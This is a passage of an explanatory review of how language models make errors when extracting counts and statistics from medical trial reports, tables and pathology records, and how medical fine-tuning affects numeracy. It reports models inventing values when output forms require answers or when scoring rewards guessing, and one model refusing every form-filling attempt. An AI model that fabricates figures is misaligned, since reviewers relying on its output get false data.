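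The Cochrane figures match those for patients in the ten-day arm who started treatment. GPT-4's numbers are the sums over the two remdesivir arms: 3 + 2 = 5 deaths and 197 + 199 = 396 patients randomised. The model almost certainly added the arms together. Yun and colleagues describe its numbers as hallucinated, but anyone can calculate them from the article.

This is better called a pooling error, and even that is debatable, because the prompt asked about remdesivir, which both arms received, and combining such arms is a common way to include a three-arm trial in a meta-analysis. GPT-4 also counted everyone randomised, unlike the Cochrane version. Counting only the 384 patients who started treatment would have given an odds ratio of 0.65 instead of 0.63, so most of the gap from 0.77 comes from adding the second arm.

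Mistral's denominator of 197 is the number of patients randomised to the ten-day arm. Yun and colleagues say its count of 2 deaths comes from the wrong time point, which is consistent with the 2 deaths in that arm by day 11. But there were also 2 deaths in the five-day arm by day 28, so the model may instead have used the right time point and the wrong arm.

The pooled odds ratio was 0.92 in all three versions, mainly because so few patients died in the trial by Spinner and colleagues. With only 3 and 4 deaths, the variance of its log odds ratio is about 0.59. The World Health Organization's Solidarity trial, the largest of the four, had a variance of about 0.008 and received 78% of the weight. Without the Spinner trial, the pooled odds ratio would still have been 0.92.

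For the Solidarity trial, both models also recorded 301 deaths with remdesivir and 303 without, instead of the 285 and 289 in the Cochrane version. Both counts were too high by similar amounts, so the trial's odds ratio changed only from 0.97 to 0.98. If only the remdesivir count had been wrong, the trial's odds ratio would have been 1.03 and the pooled one about 0.97.

An extraction error therefore matters most when it affects one arm of a heavily weighted trial, or when a meta-analysis has few events. If the trial by Spinner and colleagues had been the only one available, the review's estimate would have been 0.77, 0.63 or 0.50 depending on who extracted the data, all with very wide confidence intervals.

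### Omissions, wrong numbers and numbers that should be blank

Yun and colleagues sorted the errors of GPT-4 and Mistral into broad types:

| Type of error | GPT-4, binary | GPT-4, continuous | Mistral, binary | Mistral, continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 34 | 113 | 123 | 226 |
| "Unknown" although the reference had a value | 20 | 142 | 7 | 171 |
| Number although the reference had none | 12 | 38 | 25 | 171 |
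| Invalid format | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 |

For binary outcomes, about half of GPT-4's 66 errors were wrong numbers, and almost a third were needless unknowns, where the model answered "unknown" even though the value was available. For continuous outcomes, needless unknowns were the most common error. For example, the models often answered "unknown" when the correct value was negative. Mistral rarely answered "unknown" on binary outcomes, but it gave far more wrong numbers, so its low count of needless unknowns doesn't mean it read the text better.

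GPT-4 gave numbers for 12 blank reference values for binary outcomes and 38 for continuous ones, but it didn't necessarily invent them. The baseline scores from the stem cell trial, a continuous outcome, are an error of this kind, and they were real. GPT-4 may have invented some of the numbers in the first row. Yun and colleagues examined 136 of its errors more closely and list both invention and confusion between arms, outcomes or time points as frequent causes, but they don't report how many errors had each cause.

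Oami and colleagues counted fabricated values separately. In their first session with the standard prompt, the three models from spring 2024 had to fill 624 outcome cells in total. They omitted 224 values that were in the articles, gave 17 incorrect values and fabricated 5. Gemini 1.5 Pro made 136 of the omissions. The incorrect category covers any number from the wrong population, outcome, time point, treatment group or analysis set, so the counts don't separate wrong denominators from numbers taken from the wrong treatment group.

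Across the three models, fabrications made up a larger share of errors in background data describing the studies (14 of 164) than in outcome data (5 of about 250). Gemini 1.5 Pro produced 11 of the 14 fabrications in background data.

Li and colleagues made the largest count of errors, classifying about 22,000 across three models and several extraction strategies. Missing fields made up 87.8% of them, incorrect values 10.3%, overly general answers 1.2% and wrong units 0.7%. They call every error except a missing field "hallucinated", which is broader than the usual meaning. The model that graded the answers received only the extracted value and the reference, not the article, so it could not tell an invented number from one taken from the wrong place in the article.

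### How often models invent values

Reported rates of invented answers range from zero to about one in six. Simmons and colleagues found two invented answers in 173 fields. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, a review, cites a rate of about 2.5% for single models. Kravchuk and colleagues tested models from late 2025 with a prompt that allowed only explicitly stated counts, and the models invented one table in 300 attempts.

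Two studies of radiology reports differed on how often models made up information. In *Large Language Model Approach for Zero-Shot Information Extraction and Clustering*, a model had to extract tumour size from 135 Japanese reports on lung cancer. It made 36 errors, 23 of them on reports that gave no size. It supplied a false size in 22 cases, apparently mostly for reports without one. *Leveraging Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Interpretable Pancreatic Cystic Lesion Feature Extraction* (2025) found no invented content in what its models extracted from reports on pancreatic cysts. The models had to quote the text on which they based each answer, and at least 94.5% of each model's quotations matched the report exactly.

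The models in the pancreatic study quoted accurately but still miscounted cysts or picked the wrong cyst as the most worrying one. They also made calculation errors, at rates from 3.9% for the GPT model to 16.0% for a fine-tuned Llama model.

The rate of invented values also depends on the denominator. The 22 false sizes in the Japanese study are 16% of all 135 reports. But a model can only invent a size when the report gives none, so the number of reports without a size is a more informative denominator, and the rate among those must be higher. In a dataset where nearly every field has a true answer, a model that always guesses would still have a very low overall rate of invention.

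In at least one recent study, models invented entries more often than they omitted them. *Digital Registrar* used locally run models to extract surgical margins, the edges of the removed tissue, from cancer pathology reports. Most of the remaining errors in the lists of margins were entries with no counterpart in the reference. These had little effect on the main result because the system usually recorded the extra margins as free of cancer. It still correctly identified whether any margin contained cancer in 93% to 100% of reports, depending on the organ. The errors would have been much more serious if the system had recorded extra margins as cancerous by default.

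### Positive and examined lymph nodes

Pathology reports also contain event counts and denominators. After cancer surgery, a pathologist examines the lymph nodes the surgeon removed and reports how many contain cancer, often as a fraction such as "2/15". The event count is the number of nodes with cancer (2) and the denominator is the number examined (15), so both count nodes rather than patients.

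In *A software pipeline for medical information extraction with large language models*, accuracy was 90% for positive nodes and 87% for examined nodes, after the researchers corrected mistakes in their reference data. One error came from the text recognition software. A report gave the positive nodes in Roman numerals as "I/IV", or one of four, which the software converted to "1/9" and the model then copied. This changed the share of positive nodes from 25% to 11%, and only someone who checked the original scan would have noticed.

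*Comprehensive testing of large language models for extraction of structured data* (Grothey, Odenkirchen and colleagues, 2025) found that the best models did better. It tested models on extracting eleven items, including the numbers of nodes examined and nodes with metastases, from 579 reports on prostate cancer surgery. GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B were more than 97% accurate overall and at least 88% accurate on every item. Accuracy was generally lower for quantities than for tumour stage. GPT-4 was least accurate on the percentage of the tumour that showed the second most common growth pattern.

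Grothey and colleagues also had to handle multiple reports for 239 of the 340 patients. The first report was often preliminary, and a later one could add results from lymph nodes that arrived separately. The researchers gave priority to the latest report and used earlier ones only to fill in missing items. Without such a rule, a model could extract a node count that was correct for one report but out of date for the patient.

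Some errors in these reports are only differences in capitalization. The researchers give the example of answering "pN1", which means that the cancer has spread to nearby lymph nodes, instead of "Pn1", which means that it has grown along nerves.

### Adverse-event tables

Adverse-event tables combine most of these problems. They list many events for each arm, often at several grades of severity, and the denominators can change from row to row. People find them difficult too. *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other* cites a study in which 66.8% of meta-analyses of adverse events had at least one extraction error.

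Murton, Boulton and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Large‐Language Models for Efficient Data Extraction in Systematic Reviews*, tested GPT-4o on five trials in hypertrophic cardiomyopathy. The model's F1 was 0.50 for adverse events, compared with 0.86 for patients' baseline characteristics. The researchers scored each item as correct, incorrect or missing, so an F1 of 0.50 means about two errors for every correct item.

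The model had particular trouble with grouped grades. A trial may report events of grade 3 alone, of grades 3 and 4 together, or of any grade, and the counts can differ greatly. In the ten-day remdesivir arm, 57 of 177 patients had an increase of any grade in the liver enzyme alanine aminotransferase, but only 6 had a grade 3 increase. A model that confused the two counts would report a severe side effect in 32% of patients instead of 3%. During development, Murton and colleagues tried prompts that named each grade and prompts that left the model to find the grades, but both kinds stayed below their target F1 of 0.70.

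The same team found that asking the model for more complete results could lead it to make some up. Their first prompt for treatment results did not cover subgroups, and the first version that did retrieved very little subgroup data. They then added follow-up prompts asking for every further time point, analysis set and subgroup. With these prompts, the model found more of the real results, but it also reported time points and subgroups that were not in the articles.

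## Why do these mistakes happen?

Models have more trouble choosing which result to extract and keeping its parts together than copying a few digits, which rarely seems to be a problem. Table layout, the design of the output form and training that rewards guessing may also contribute. Researchers have run experiments on several of these causes, but mostly with tasks other than extracting medical numbers.

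### Binding failures

Tan and D'Souza tested GPT-5.2 and the open model Qwen3-VL on 52 papers from five fields, using tasks that required progressively more binding. In the hardest task, the models had to extract full association records, which list each pair of variables with the statistical method, the effect size and any conditions. A record counted as correct only if every required field matched.

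The table shows average F1 scores when the models received one paper at a time.

| What the model had to extract | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| One property of the study | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Two or three properties of the study, bound together | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| One property of the analysis | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Several properties of the analysis, bound together (including full records) | 0.22 | 0.22 |
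| Full association records alone | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Scores also fell on the nine medical papers, which related body measurements to eye conditions. For properties of the study, GPT-5.2's score fell from 0.56 to 0.19 and Qwen3-VL's from 0.80 to 0.37.

Part of the decline may come from the difficulty of extracting population rather than from binding. Every bound record about a study included its population, which the models extracted poorly even alone. Across all conditions, their F1 was 0.35 for population, 0.70 for sample size and 0.72 for country. If errors in the fields were independent, a record that paired population with sample size would score about 0.35 × 0.70 = 0.25, close to the actual average of 0.24 for bound study records. F1 scores aren't probabilities, so this is only a rough check, but the drop could come mostly from population.

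The wrong answers are better evidence of binding failures. In the tasks that asked for pairs of variables, 688 of 4,430 wrong predictions (15.5%) had the right two variables but with the predictor and outcome swapped. A similar mistake in a trial would be to swap the counts for the drug and placebo arms, which would change the cardolexin odds ratio from 0.5 to 2.

In the two most complex tasks, 518 of 2,403 wrong predictions (21.6%) linked a real pair of variables to the wrong method, effect size or condition. This happened most often in papers that used the same variables in several analyses.

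Models also left out more when a paper contained more results. For full association records, average recall was 0.45 in papers with one to five records and 0.32 in papers with 31 or more. These figures are hard to reconcile with an F1 of 0.00 on the same task. With a recall of 0.32, F1 would round to zero only if the models produced hundreds of wrong records for every right one, and the study reports far fewer and doesn't explain the discrepancy. It is safer to conclude that full records were much harder to extract than single properties, not that the models never got one right.

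One comparison isolated a possible cause, the amount of text in the prompt. When Tan and D'Souza put all the papers from a field into one prompt instead of supplying them separately, overall F1 fell from 0.35 to 0.18 for Qwen3-VL and from 0.28 to 0.24 for GPT-5.2. The papers and questions were the same, so the extra text probably made it harder to match each fact to its paper.

The study has several limits. One person prepared the reference answers, and a language model judged the borderline matches. The medical papers reported associations, not results from treatment trials. The models also had no tools, so they could not search a paper again or check their answers with code. The agent programs that Xie and colleagues tested could do both, and the best got most trial results completely right.

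### Choosing the wrong result

A model can also read every number correctly and still return results that the reviewer didn't want. In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Evaluating LLM-Based Extraction of Meta-Analytic Data from Scientific Papers*, Gulikers (2026) tried to separate this problem from misreading. The thesis used 56 papers from a meta-analysis of how well people learn from social robots. For each experimental condition, the models had to extract the number of participants and the mean and standard deviation before and after the lesson.

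Gulikers tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and the preview versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Each model received the papers in three forms: as PDFs, as structured text, and as PDFs with cropped images of tables and figures. F1 for the 12 combinations ranged from 0.70 to 0.81. Recall was between 0.81 and 0.89, but precision was only between 0.61 and 0.76. The models therefore found most of the required numbers but also returned many that were wrong or that the meta-analysis did not use.

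Gulikers then retested the models on 17 papers for which they had repeatedly chosen the wrong results. This time, the prompt specified the condition, outcome and comparison for each result, and the time point where necessary. F1 scores for all 12 combinations improved, from between 0.40 and 0.48 to between 0.77 and 0.89. GPT-5.2's score on PDFs rose from 0.41 to 0.87.

This is experimental evidence that choosing the target causes many errors, but the gain is probably larger than on ordinary papers. Gulikers selected the 17 papers because the models had failed on them, and each combination was run only once, so some scores might have improved by chance. The original prompt also asked for many descriptive details, which encouraged the models to list every plausible result. Gulikers later tried other prompts that did not name the targets, and these gave modest improvements.

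F1 was also high, between 0.87 and 0.94, in papers where a model returned the same number of results as the reference. This happened in 31 to 41 of the 56 papers, depending on the combination. These papers may simply have been easier.

Suppose the cardolexin trial reports three outcomes at four time points, both for everyone randomised and for those who completed treatment. That makes 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 comparisons between the arms, and a model asked to list every result has to find them all. A prompt that asks for deaths by day 90 among everyone randomised identifies one comparison, so the model has to find only four numbers.

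Suppose a review needs three of the 24 comparisons and the prompt asks only for "the results". A model that copied all 24 perfectly would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 12.5% and an F1 of 22%. A model that tried to choose could pick the wrong three, and one that reported everything would have to keep many similar sets of numbers apart in a long answer. This probably explains much of the gap between GPT-5.2's low scores in Tan and D'Souza's study and its 94.5% of complete tables in the study by Kravchuk and colleagues, who named the exact four counts they wanted.

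### Tables and figures

A table has two dimensions, but a text prompt is a single sequence of words and numbers. Take a small side-effect table from the cardolexin trial:

| Event | Cardolexin | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Headache | 14 | 9 |
| Nausea | 11 | 16 |

Written row by row without any markers, it becomes:

> Event Cardolexin Placebo Headache 14 9 Nausea 11 16

The number 16 is still close to "Nausea", but it is now far from "Placebo". To link the two, a model has to identify 16 as the second number in its row and placebo as the second arm in the header. That is easy with two arms but harder with ten columns, or if the conversion drops an empty cell and shifts the remaining values to the left. Writing the table column by column puts each number close to its arm but may leave it far from its event.

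Ma, Chithanar and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve*. They generated 256-cell tables in five shapes, from 64 rows and 4 columns to 4 rows and 64 columns, and wrote each table out both ways. The column version gave each header once, directly before its values. Three small models had to find the row with a given value and return that row's value from another named column. Both versions used the same tables, questions and answers, so only the layout could explain a difference in accuracy.

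For the tallest tables, writing row by row was better by 42 to 54 percentage points. For the widest tables, writing column by column was better by 35 to 59 points. The errors of one model, Qwen Coder 3B, show which link was lost in the worse format:

| Table | Written | Value from the right row | Value from the right column | Right value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 rows, 64 columns | Row by row | 69.0% | 4.0% | 2.7% |
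| 64 rows, 4 columns | Column by column | 7.0% | 77.0% | 6.7% |

In tests by Ma and colleagues, the model usually returned a value that appeared in the table, often from the right row or the right column but not both. Many errors in medical extraction look similar, such as a count for the right event but from the wrong study arm. However, the researchers used invented tables and models with only a few billion parameters, and they did not identify what happens inside the models.

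Layout may matter less for current frontier models. In Gulikers's thesis, structured text often scored higher than the original PDF, but no difference between input forms was statistically significant in paper-by-paper comparisons. Row-by-row text also worked best for tables with many rows and few columns, the shape that tables of side effects tend to have.

One way to reduce the distance between a number and its label is to repeat the column header in every row, as in "Nausea: Cardolexin 11, Placebo 16". *TABQAWORLD* (2026) suggests that this helps models connect cells with their headers. Its evidence is based on the models' attention (how they internally weight different parts of the input), which is less direct than a test of accuracy.

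Medical tables are often more complicated than the ones in these experiments. *LTEM* (2026), a paper on text formats for tables, notes that older test sets are mostly simple grids, with too few merged cells and layered headers. In a trial report, the heading "Cardolexin" may span two columns, "any grade" and "grade 3 or higher". A plain-text version may print the heading only once, leaving the second column without a drug name. This could explain some of the confusion between grades that Murton and colleagues found, though they did not test it.

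Figures are harder still because the numbers usually aren't printed. The best F1 of any combination in the thesis was 0.90 for results in running text, 0.84 for tables and 0.71 for figures. Figures scored lowest even though Gulikers allowed an error of 4% for values read from them, compared with 1% for text and tables. Of the 18 papers with genuine extraction failures in a manual review, 15 reported their results in figures.

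To read a bar chart, a model has to match each bar to the legend, estimate its height from the axis, and work out whether the error bars show standard deviations, standard errors or confidence intervals. Models were least accurate at reading the error bars. These are often much shorter than the bars themselves, so a misreading of the same size is a larger proportion of the value. For example, an error of half a unit is 1% of a mean of 50 but 10% of a standard deviation of 5.

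### How models represent numbers

Before a language model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer divides it into tokens. According to the review *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), standard tokenizers split numbers by which characters often occur together in the training text, not by place value. The same number can be split differently in different contexts.

The way a model splits numbers into tokens can affect its arithmetic. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, describe how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a separate token for every number of up to three digits and split longer numbers from the left, so 1234567 would become 123, 456 and 7. When people add numbers on paper, they align the digits from the right, but groups formed from the left don't line up if the numbers have different lengths. Singh and Strouse added commas, as in 1,234,567, to force the groups to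 start from the right. Accuracy improved greatly, though the gain was smaller in larger models.

Tokenization may also explain a well-known mistake in which models rank 9.11 above 9.9. The tokens after the decimal point are often 11 and 9, and 11 is the larger whole number. The review presents tokenization as a cause of this mistake, but the example alone doesn't prove it. A model that made this mistake could misidentify the largest tumour in a report, even if it copied the sizes correctly.

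A model doesn't need to understand place value to copy a number, because it only has to reproduce the same tokens in the same order. For GPT-4, a count such as 285 was a single token. *SepSeq* (2026) tested copying on lists of random numbers with three decimal places. The model Qwen3-30B made errors on lists of more than 256 numbers, but it copied every list up to that length exactly, and a 2×2 table has only four numbers.

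When models fail at copying, they seem to lose track of their position in the sequence rather than misread digits. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), one model copied sequences exactly up to 420 items, then began to leave out whole blocks. Another was exact up to 448 items, then repeated parts of the sequence. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) found failures on strings made of only two symbols, where many stretches look alike. Fine-tuning one small model on such strings did not solve the problem.

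*Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) suggests that splitting numbers into several tokens makes long transcriptions more fragile, because it lengthens the output and makes small copying errors easier to make. This could matter when someone asks a model to reproduce a complete side-effect table. A table with 150 events and two arms would have 300 counts, more than Qwen3-30B could copy without error. Token splitting is unlikely to explain a wrong death count in a short record.

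Arithmetic still causes errors when the required number has to be calculated. In one of the papers Gulikers used, a table gave results for boys and girls separately, but the meta-analysis needed one group. Several combinations of model and input found the right rows but calculated the wrong standard deviation. The correct formula, with group sizes $n_1$ and $n_2$, means $m_1$ and $m_2$, and standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, is

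$$s = \sqrt{\frac{(n_1-1)s_1^2 + (n_2-1)s_2^2 + \frac{n_1 n_2}{n_1+n_2}(m_1-m_2)^2}{n_1+n_2-1}}$$

Suppose 20 boys have a mean score of 10 and 20 girls have a mean of 14, with a standard deviation of 2 in each group. The combined standard deviation is 2.83. A model that averaged the two standard deviations would return 2, which looks reasonable but is too low because it leaves out the difference between the group means.

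### Required fields and the incentive to guess

Software usually needs a model's output in a fixed form, such as JSON, a text format with named fields. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested whether the form itself can make models invent answers. In the main test, 13 models received social media posts with like and reply counts but not the text of any reply. They had to describe how people had reacted, which was impossible to know.

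Usman gave the models the same posts and question and changed only the output format. The models answered in ordinary prose, in a form that allowed "insufficient evidence", or in a form that required an answer in every field. The table shows how often six of the models invented a reaction.

| Model | Prose | Form with "insufficient evidence" | Form with required answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
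| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

The required fields clearly caused GPT-5.5's invented answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 avoided inventing answers by refusing to fill in the form in all 40 attempts, which would stop an automated system from working. Adding an option to abstain stopped GPT-5.5 from inventing answers and mostly stopped Claude Opus 4.8, but all nine open models still invented answers in at least 60% of attempts. Telling the models not to infer people's reactions had no effect on four of the six models tested with required fields.

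The type of field also mattered. In another test, GPT-5.5 had to fill in a form about a customer's phone call without a transcript. It invented the customer's mood in all 20 attempts because it had to choose from a fixed list, but it never invented a quotation because it could write "no quote available" in the text field. A required number field cannot hold such a phrase either, so it might also lead the model to invent a value.

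Usman did not test medical numbers, so the rates may not apply to them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented a crowd's reactions in 90% of attempts with required fields but never invented anything about the customer. However, Usman's results fit the very low rate of invented tables that Kravchuk and colleagues found when the prompt allowed the model to abstain.

Some prompts even tell models to fill in missing values. *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of structured output from images, tells models to use default values when a required field is missing from the source. The default for text is usually a hash sign, which is easy to notice, but for a fixed list it may be the first option. If a medical form used that rule for "Did any patient die?" and listed "yes" first, a report that didn't mention deaths would produce a false "yes".

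Training may create a more general tendency to guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models invent facts partly because most tests give a lucky guess a higher score than an admission of uncertainty. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, even a guess with a 10% chance of being right raises the expected score. If a wrong answer instead loses one point and "I don't know" still earns nothing, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. This is a theoretical argument about training and testing in general, not an experiment on extraction.

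Extraction tests can create the same incentive. If a test scores only the fields that have a true value, leaving a field blank never earns credit. *ExtractBench* (2026), a test on business documents, gives credit for a correct blank and penalises an invented value. But when the document does contain a value, a wrong answer and a blank get the same score. Guessing therefore raises the expected score whenever the chance of guessing correctly is higher than the chance that the document contains no value. Even with only a 30% chance of being right, it is better to guess if the chance that there is no value is 20%.

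Models differ greatly in how often they guess. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by the AI model comparison company Artificial Analysis, measures how well models answer factual questions from memory. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct, including refusals. In autumn 2026, this rate was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for its predecessor.

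These hallucination rates are wrong answers as a share of the questions a model did not answer correctly, rather than of all questions. A model that answered 90 of 100 questions correctly, got five wrong and declined to answer five would have a rate of 50%. The test also measures recall of facts, whereas an extraction model has the source document in its prompt. The test can therefore show that the tendency to guess varies between models, but not which model will invent the fewest trial results.

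Facts a model remembers from training may also override the document. *HealthContradict* (2025) gave small models health questions together with correct or misleading documents. Llama 3.1 8B kept a wrong answer despite a correct document in 66.5% of cases, and changed a right answer after reading a misleading one in 58.7%. In extraction, remembered facts might lead a model to return a trial's well-known main result instead of the less familiar number the reviewer requested.

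That remains a suggestion, because *HealthContradict* didn't test number extraction. Oami and colleagues compared open-access and paywalled articles, but their comparison could not show whether memory had caused particular errors. A direct test would change the death count in a well-known trial report and check whether the model returns the altered number or the original.

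## Does more medical training make models better with numbers?

General medical training has not reliably made models better with numbers, and several medically trained models do clearly worse than the models they were built from. The losses tend to be small when a model has to read out one value and large when it has to compare or count several. General medical training here means continued pretraining on medical text or fine-tuning on general medical instructions, not training on the extraction task itself.

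### A test with vital signs

The most direct evidence comes from ClinicNumRobBench, a benchmark that Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?*, built from MIMIC-IV, a research database of hospital records. They took vital signs for 200 patients, with 1 to 50 records each. An invented patient with three records might look like this:

| Time | Heart rate | Blood pressure |
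|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | 80 | 124/76 |
| 16:00 | 104 | 110/70 |
| 18:00 | 112 | 96/60 |

The benchmark covers four operations:

| Operation | Questions | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 240 | What was the heart rate at 16:00? | 104 |
| Arithmetic | 600 | What was the mean arterial pressure at 18:00? | 60 + (96 − 60)/3 = 72 |
| Comparison | 383 | When did the heart rate first exceed 100? | 16:00 |
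| Counting | 201 | How many records have a shock index (heart rate divided by the upper blood pressure) above 0.7? | 2 |

The paper gives a total of 1,624 questions, although these counts add up to 1,424.

Each question comes with the patient's records written in three ways. The structured format lists field names and values. The fixed template puts every record into the same full sentence, with names and units spelled out. The note-style format uses phrases from real patient notes, such as "HR 112, BP 96/60", with the values replaced. The measurements are meant to be identical in all three, so a difference in score should come from how they are written.

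Nguyen and colleagues tested 17 models, asked each to reason step by step, and required an exact answer. In the structured format, 16 of the 17 scored above 85% on retrieval, which means reading a value out of a record. Scores varied widely on operations that involve the whole series, from 2% to 95% on comparison and from 15% to 83% on counting.

### Medical models against their bases

Six of the 17 models were medical, and the test also included the general models they were built on. The table shows accuracy in the structured format, with the medical model first and its base second.

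| Medical model | Base model | Retrieval | Arithmetic | Comparison | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 4B | 97.5 / 100 | 71.3 / 79.2 | 1.6 / 63.5 | 15.9 / 41.8 |
| MediPhi | Phi-3.5-mini | 94.6 / 98.3 | 22.0 / 75.8 | 29.5 / 53.3 | 15.9 / 55.2 |
| Meditron3 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | 98.3 / 100 | 83.3 / 89.2 | 36.3 / 67.4 | 50.3 / 60.2 |
| Meditron3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 75.8 / 95.0 | 43.3 / 60.8 | 2.4 / 18.4 | 15.4 / 15.9 |
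| UltraMedical 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 89.6 / 95.0 | 66.7 / 60.8 | 27.2 / 18.4 | 31.3 / 15.9 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 97.1 / 95.0 | 59.8 / 60.8 | 49.6 / 18.4 | 35.3 / 15.9 |

The base model scored higher in 18 of the 24 comparisons. On retrieval, the operation closest to extracting a stated number, five of the six medical models scored within about five points of their base models.

Two of the largest gaps probably overstate the loss of numerical skill. MedGemma got 6 of the 383 comparison questions right (1.6%). No patient had more than 50 records, so giving the time of a randomly chosen record would be right at least 2% of the time. A score below that suggests MedGemma often didn't answer in the required form, for instance by returning the highest heart rate instead of the time it occurred. Nguyen and colleagues don't report how many answers had the wrong form. But MedGemma got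 71% of the arithmetic questions right, so it could evidently read the records and calculate with them.

The other doubtful gap is in arithmetic, where MediPhi scored 22% and its base model, Phi-3.5-mini, scored 75.8%. The results table lists Phi-3.5-mini as running in a reasoning mode, which may have given it an advantage. Qwen3 8B, which was tested with and without reasoning, rose from 71% to 94% on comparison with it, but only from 95% to 97% on arithmetic. A weaker model might gain more, but reasoning seems unlikely to explain all of the 54-point difference.

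UltraMedical and HuatuoGPT-o1 are the exceptions. Their developers fine-tuned them on reasoning traces, which are worked answers that set out each step. Both did much better than Llama 3.1 on comparison and counting, so medical training doesn't have to weaken these skills. On note-style text, however, UltraMedical scored below Llama 3.1 on all four operations, while HuatuoGPT-o1 kept a small lead on comparison (27.9% against 25.5%) and counting (25.9% against 20.9%).

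### The cost of note-style text

General models also scored lower on note-style text. GPT-5 fell only from 100% to 98.8% on retrieval, but from 86.7% to 72.2% on comparison and from 78.6% to 62.2% on counting. On comparison, GPT-4.1-mini fell from 95.3% to 83.0% and Llama 3.3 70B from 93.7% to 79.4%. The medical models often lost fewer points, but several of them had very low scores to begin with.

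To find the cause, Nguyen and colleagues returned to the fixed template, changed one feature at a time and measured how each change affected counting. Reordering the vital signs or changing the punctuation between them usually made little difference. Abbreviating the names and omitting the units hurt counting more, probably because full names and units help match a number to the right measurement. The table compares the drop in performance when both of these changes were made at once with the total drop from switching to note-style text.

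| Model | Fixed template | Abbreviated, no units | Note-style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 43.8% | 30.8% | 30.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 59.7% | 44.8% | 38.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.2% | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 82.1% | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning | 82.6% | 80.6% | 63.2% |

Abbreviations and missing units account for most of the loss in the first three models. They account for only about 3 of the 10 points lost by GPT-4.1-mini and 2 of the 19 lost by Qwen3 with reasoning. GPT-5 wasn't part of this test.

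Some of the remaining loss may come from length, since the note-style records averaged 1,480 tokens against 551 for the fixed template. Some may also come from benchmark errors. Nguyen and colleagues checked 100 of the rewritten outputs by hand and found 96% correct. If 4% of single records contain a wrong value, about a third of ten-record series would contain at least one error. These errors would hardly affect retrieval, which uses one record, but could lower scores on counting, which uses all ten. They would affect fewer than a third of counting questions, because an error matters only if it concerns the vital sign in the question.

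### Why medical training can weaken numerical skill

Medical training changes weights that the model also uses for arithmetic and following instructions, and nothing in a purely medical dataset preserves those abilities. Researchers call the resulting loss catastrophic forgetting.

One explanation from earlier research is that fine-tuning often uses answers that the model would be unlikely to generate, and learning them can force large changes to its weights. *Finetuning with Sampling* (Karan, Chen and Du, 2026) adopts this explanation and proposes rewriting the training data while keeping the training method the same. A program repeatedly proposes new wordings for an expert answer, rejects any that lose the original content, and favours those to which the model assigns a higher probability.

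Karan and colleagues trained models on chemistry problems with either the original answers or rewritten ones. The model trained on the rewritten answers did better at chemistry and kept more of its earlier abilities, which were measured with MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and AMC, a set of competition mathematics problems. How much of its earlier ability a model loses can therefore depend on how the training answers are written, even when the subject stays the same.

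The results also depend on training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026), larger learning rates could improve Llama 3.1 8B on a new task but caused substantial drops in its earlier abilities. In Qwen2.5 models, the drops in different earlier abilities were highly correlated. A medical model that has become worse at following instructions may therefore also have become worse at arithmetic.

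Continued pretraining on medical text can also weaken arithmetic. For *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) trained eight Qwen models on German medical web pages, then merged each trained model with its original by interpolating between their weights. The table shows accuracy at each stage on a German version of GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems.

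| Model | Original | After medical pretraining | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 4.3% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 24.7% | 32.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 44.5% | 40.7% | 45.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.0% | 62.8% | 65.7% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 9.4% | 5.1% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 34.7% | 32.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 71.2% | 57.9% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.8% | 72.0% | 76.2% |

Accuracy fell in seven of the eight models after pretraining, but merging raised six of the eight above their original scores. Better arithmetic may not explain all of the gains. Qwen2.5 7B improved by almost 18 points, and some of that could come from better German comprehension, since both the training text and the test were in German.

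Narrow instruction data may be another cause. Theimer-Lienhard, El-Amin and colleagues (2026), in *Fully Open Meditron*, describe a medical training set that begins with 216,719 examples from public sources. About 84% of these are questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Such questions teach medical facts and how to choose between answers, but they offer little practice in finding the first of 30 readings that crosses a threshold. The same paper reports results on IFEval, which tests whether models obey instructions that a program can check, such as a required format:

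| Base model | Base score | Medical version | Medical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 84.7% | Meditron | 58.0% |
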